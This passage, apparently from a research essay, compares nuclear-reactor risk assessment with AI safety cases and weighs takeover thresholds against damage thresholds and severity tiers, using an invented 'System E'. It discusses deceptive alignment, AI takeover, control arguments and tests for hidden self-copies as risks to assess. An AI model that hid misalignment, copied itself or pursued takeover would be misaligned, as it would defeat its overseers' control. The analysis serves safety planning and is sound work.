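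The British safety engineer F. R. Farmer argued in 1967 against dividing accidents into credible and incredible ones. He proposed plotting the size of a release against its frequency and setting a frequency limit that fell as releases got larger, similar to a limit on the exceedance curve. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated how often many different sequences of failures would occur, and found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that had dominated licensing. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a stuck valve and operators who misread what was happening.

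Probabilistic assessment had its own gaps. A 1978 review concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainty. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled the cooling of several reactors at once, whereas most probabilistic studies had covered one reactor at a time. American regulators now use probabilities alongside a fixed set of accidents that every plant must be able to withstand.

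AI takeover is a dramatic event that may draw attention away from smaller failures, as the large pipe break once did for reactors. The comparison is imperfect, because a takeover would be worse than a pipe break. Probabilities will also be harder to estimate for AI. Reactor engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed, but almost nobody has comparable data on misaligned agents.

### Starting from hazardous events

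Feakins and colleagues recommend that AI developers start as other safety engineers do, by describing the system and its surroundings and identifying *hazardous events*, meaning events that can cause harm. Engineers then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and decide how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI instead tend to show, after development, that nobody could find a problem with the model. They compare this with aviation, where aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and passing the tests is only one step.

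For a coding agent, one hazardous event might be sending a faulty update to every customer. The developer first tries to eliminate the hazard by removing the agent's permission to send updates. If the agent needs that permission, the developer can make the event less likely by testing each update, or less severe by releasing updates in stages. A named person then accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it. The event belongs on the list of hazardous events whether the agent causes it while trying to take over, while trying to finish a task, or by accident, although the agent's aim affects how likely the event is.

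This approach suits a damage threshold well, though the paper's example doesn't quite follow it. Feakins and colleagues list two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its misalignment, and the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction. By their own definitions, both look more like *hazards*, or potential sources of harm, because a deceptive model harms nobody until it acts. A developer who started from deceptive alignment would again be testing for a property of the model.

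They also notice that the usual way of combining probability and severity fails for extinction. If the severity is treated as infinite, even a negligible probability seems to outweigh everything else. They propose using the British regulatory principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. But if the harm is infinite, no precaution that lowers its probability can cost too much. The principle works only if somebody gives extinction a finite weight or sets a separate limit on its probability.

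### Four rules applied to one model

Suppose System E, another invented system, has a negligible chance of taking over in any setting. Inside its developer's company, where it can change live software and manage cloud machines, it has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss. Through a public interface, where it can only answer questions and edit files that users upload, it has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million loss. It causes no deaths. The damage threshold is the one in the sample claim above, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a loss of more than $1 billion.

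A developer could *replace* the takeover threshold with this damage threshold. System E would then be above the threshold inside the company and below it in public use. The developer could no longer rely on inability for internal use, but could still rely on it for the public version. The drawback is that a model capable of a bloodless takeover could stay below the threshold.

The developer could instead keep the takeover threshold and add the damage threshold. The results for System E are the same, but a system capable of a bloodless takeover no longer passes. The developer could also respond differently to each threshold. It might restrict access to a system that crosses the damage threshold and stop using one that crosses the takeover threshold.

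*Severity tiers* set lower probability limits for larger losses. For example, the developer might accept a loss above $1 million once in 10 years, above $100 million once in 1,000 years and above $1 billion once in 10,000 years, with a limit of one in a billion a year for takeover. System E exceeds the $1 billion limit fivefold when used inside the company but meets all the limits in public use. Tiers can also rule out systems that a single damage threshold would allow. A system with a 1 in 20 chance each year of a $900 million loss is below the $1 billion threshold but exceeds the $100 million limit fiftyfold.

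Finally, the developer could keep only the takeover threshold and handle lesser harm through ordinary safeguards. System E would then pass in both settings. This could be just as safe in practice. If System E can update only 1% of machines until a person approves the rest, and losses are proportional to the number of machines, a $2 billion loss falls to $20 million. CrowdStrike said after the outage that it would release such updates in stages. But under this rule, nobody has to show that the staging works before System E is put to use.

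Insurance is a weak substitute for that requirement. Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, partly because policy limits were low. The companies had to bear the rest unless they could recover it from CrowdStrike.

| Rule | Internal use | Public interface | What could slip through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the takeover threshold | Above the threshold | Below it | A takeover with few deaths and low losses |
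| Add a damage threshold | Above the damage threshold only | Below both | Frequent losses just under $1 billion |
| Use severity tiers | Exceeds the $1 billion limit | Within all limits | Harm with a badly estimated probability |
| Keep only the takeover threshold | Below the threshold | Below it | Any lesser harm that the safeguards fail to stop |

Whether System E crosses the threshold in public use depends on what the $10 million covers. If it is the loss to one customer, and the same fault hits 200 customers on the same day, the total is again $2 billion. The result would then depend on how likely such a shared fault is, which nobody can determine by testing one copy.

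Adding a damage threshold seems the best of the four rules for now. Tiers are better in principle, but they require a credible probability for every level of harm, and developers would struggle to produce one for even a single level. A developer could add tiers later as the evidence improves. Keeping only the takeover threshold is reasonable if another rule already requires the developer to prove that its safeguards work, because that rule would serve the same purpose as a damage threshold.

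### What a damage threshold would cost

A damage threshold would end some inability arguments earlier. System E's developer would need monitoring, restricted permissions and a control argument for internal use, possibly years before the system could take over. If models kept crossing thresholds without anything bad happening, people might also stop taking the thresholds seriously. Stix and colleagues similarly worry about "crying wolf" when people use the term "loss of control" for minor events.

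But the inability argument fails only in settings with dangerous access, and a developer can sometimes restore it by removing that access. The argument that System E's developer loses also never gave a reason to think a $2 billion loss wouldn't happen. The harder problem is that removing access makes agents less useful. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems broad access, even in high-stakes settings, so many developers will probably accept the extra work of a control argument rather than restrict their agents.

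A second drawback is that a damage-based threshold draws attention away from takeover. If a team can build ten good evaluations a year and uses six on hospital networks and update channels, it has four left for takeover. Someone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than any other outcome could reasonably call this a bad trade. Some of the work, such as simulating networks and tightening permissions, also helps against takeover, but a test of whether a model can keep hidden copies running for months is of little use for assessing faulty updates. Setting the damage figure high would limit the number of scenarios to test. A separate takeover limit would prevent a developer from offsetting a higher chance of takeover with fewer small accidents, but takeover would still get somewhat less attention.

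The third drawback is false precision. Even after the CrowdStrike outage, estimates of the insured losses varied widely. Parametrix estimated $540 million to $1.08 billion, while the analytics firm CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. Estimates of the damage System E might do next year would be much less certain.

Uncertainty in the estimate matters more when the estimate is close to the threshold. If both figures for System E could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the public loss is between $2.5 million and $40 million, well below the $1 billion threshold. The internal loss is between $500 million and $8 billion, so the developer can't tell whether it exceeds the threshold and should treat the threshold as crossed. A takeover threshold doesn't avoid this uncertainty, because "might succeed in taking over" also implies a probability, though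 developers can leave it unstated.

If even rough probabilities prove impossible to defend, developers could all use the same fixed assumptions, as the chemical industry does. They might assume that the model misuses every permission it has, that monitoring fails and that the company recovers only from backups the model can't reach. The resulting estimate of the loss would be too high for most companies, as Quest Consultants' complaint about chemical plants suggests, and it wouldn't show how likely the loss was. But people could compare estimates across models, and a developer couldn't lower its estimate by choosing optimistic probabilities. It would have to remove some of the model's access or improve its backups.
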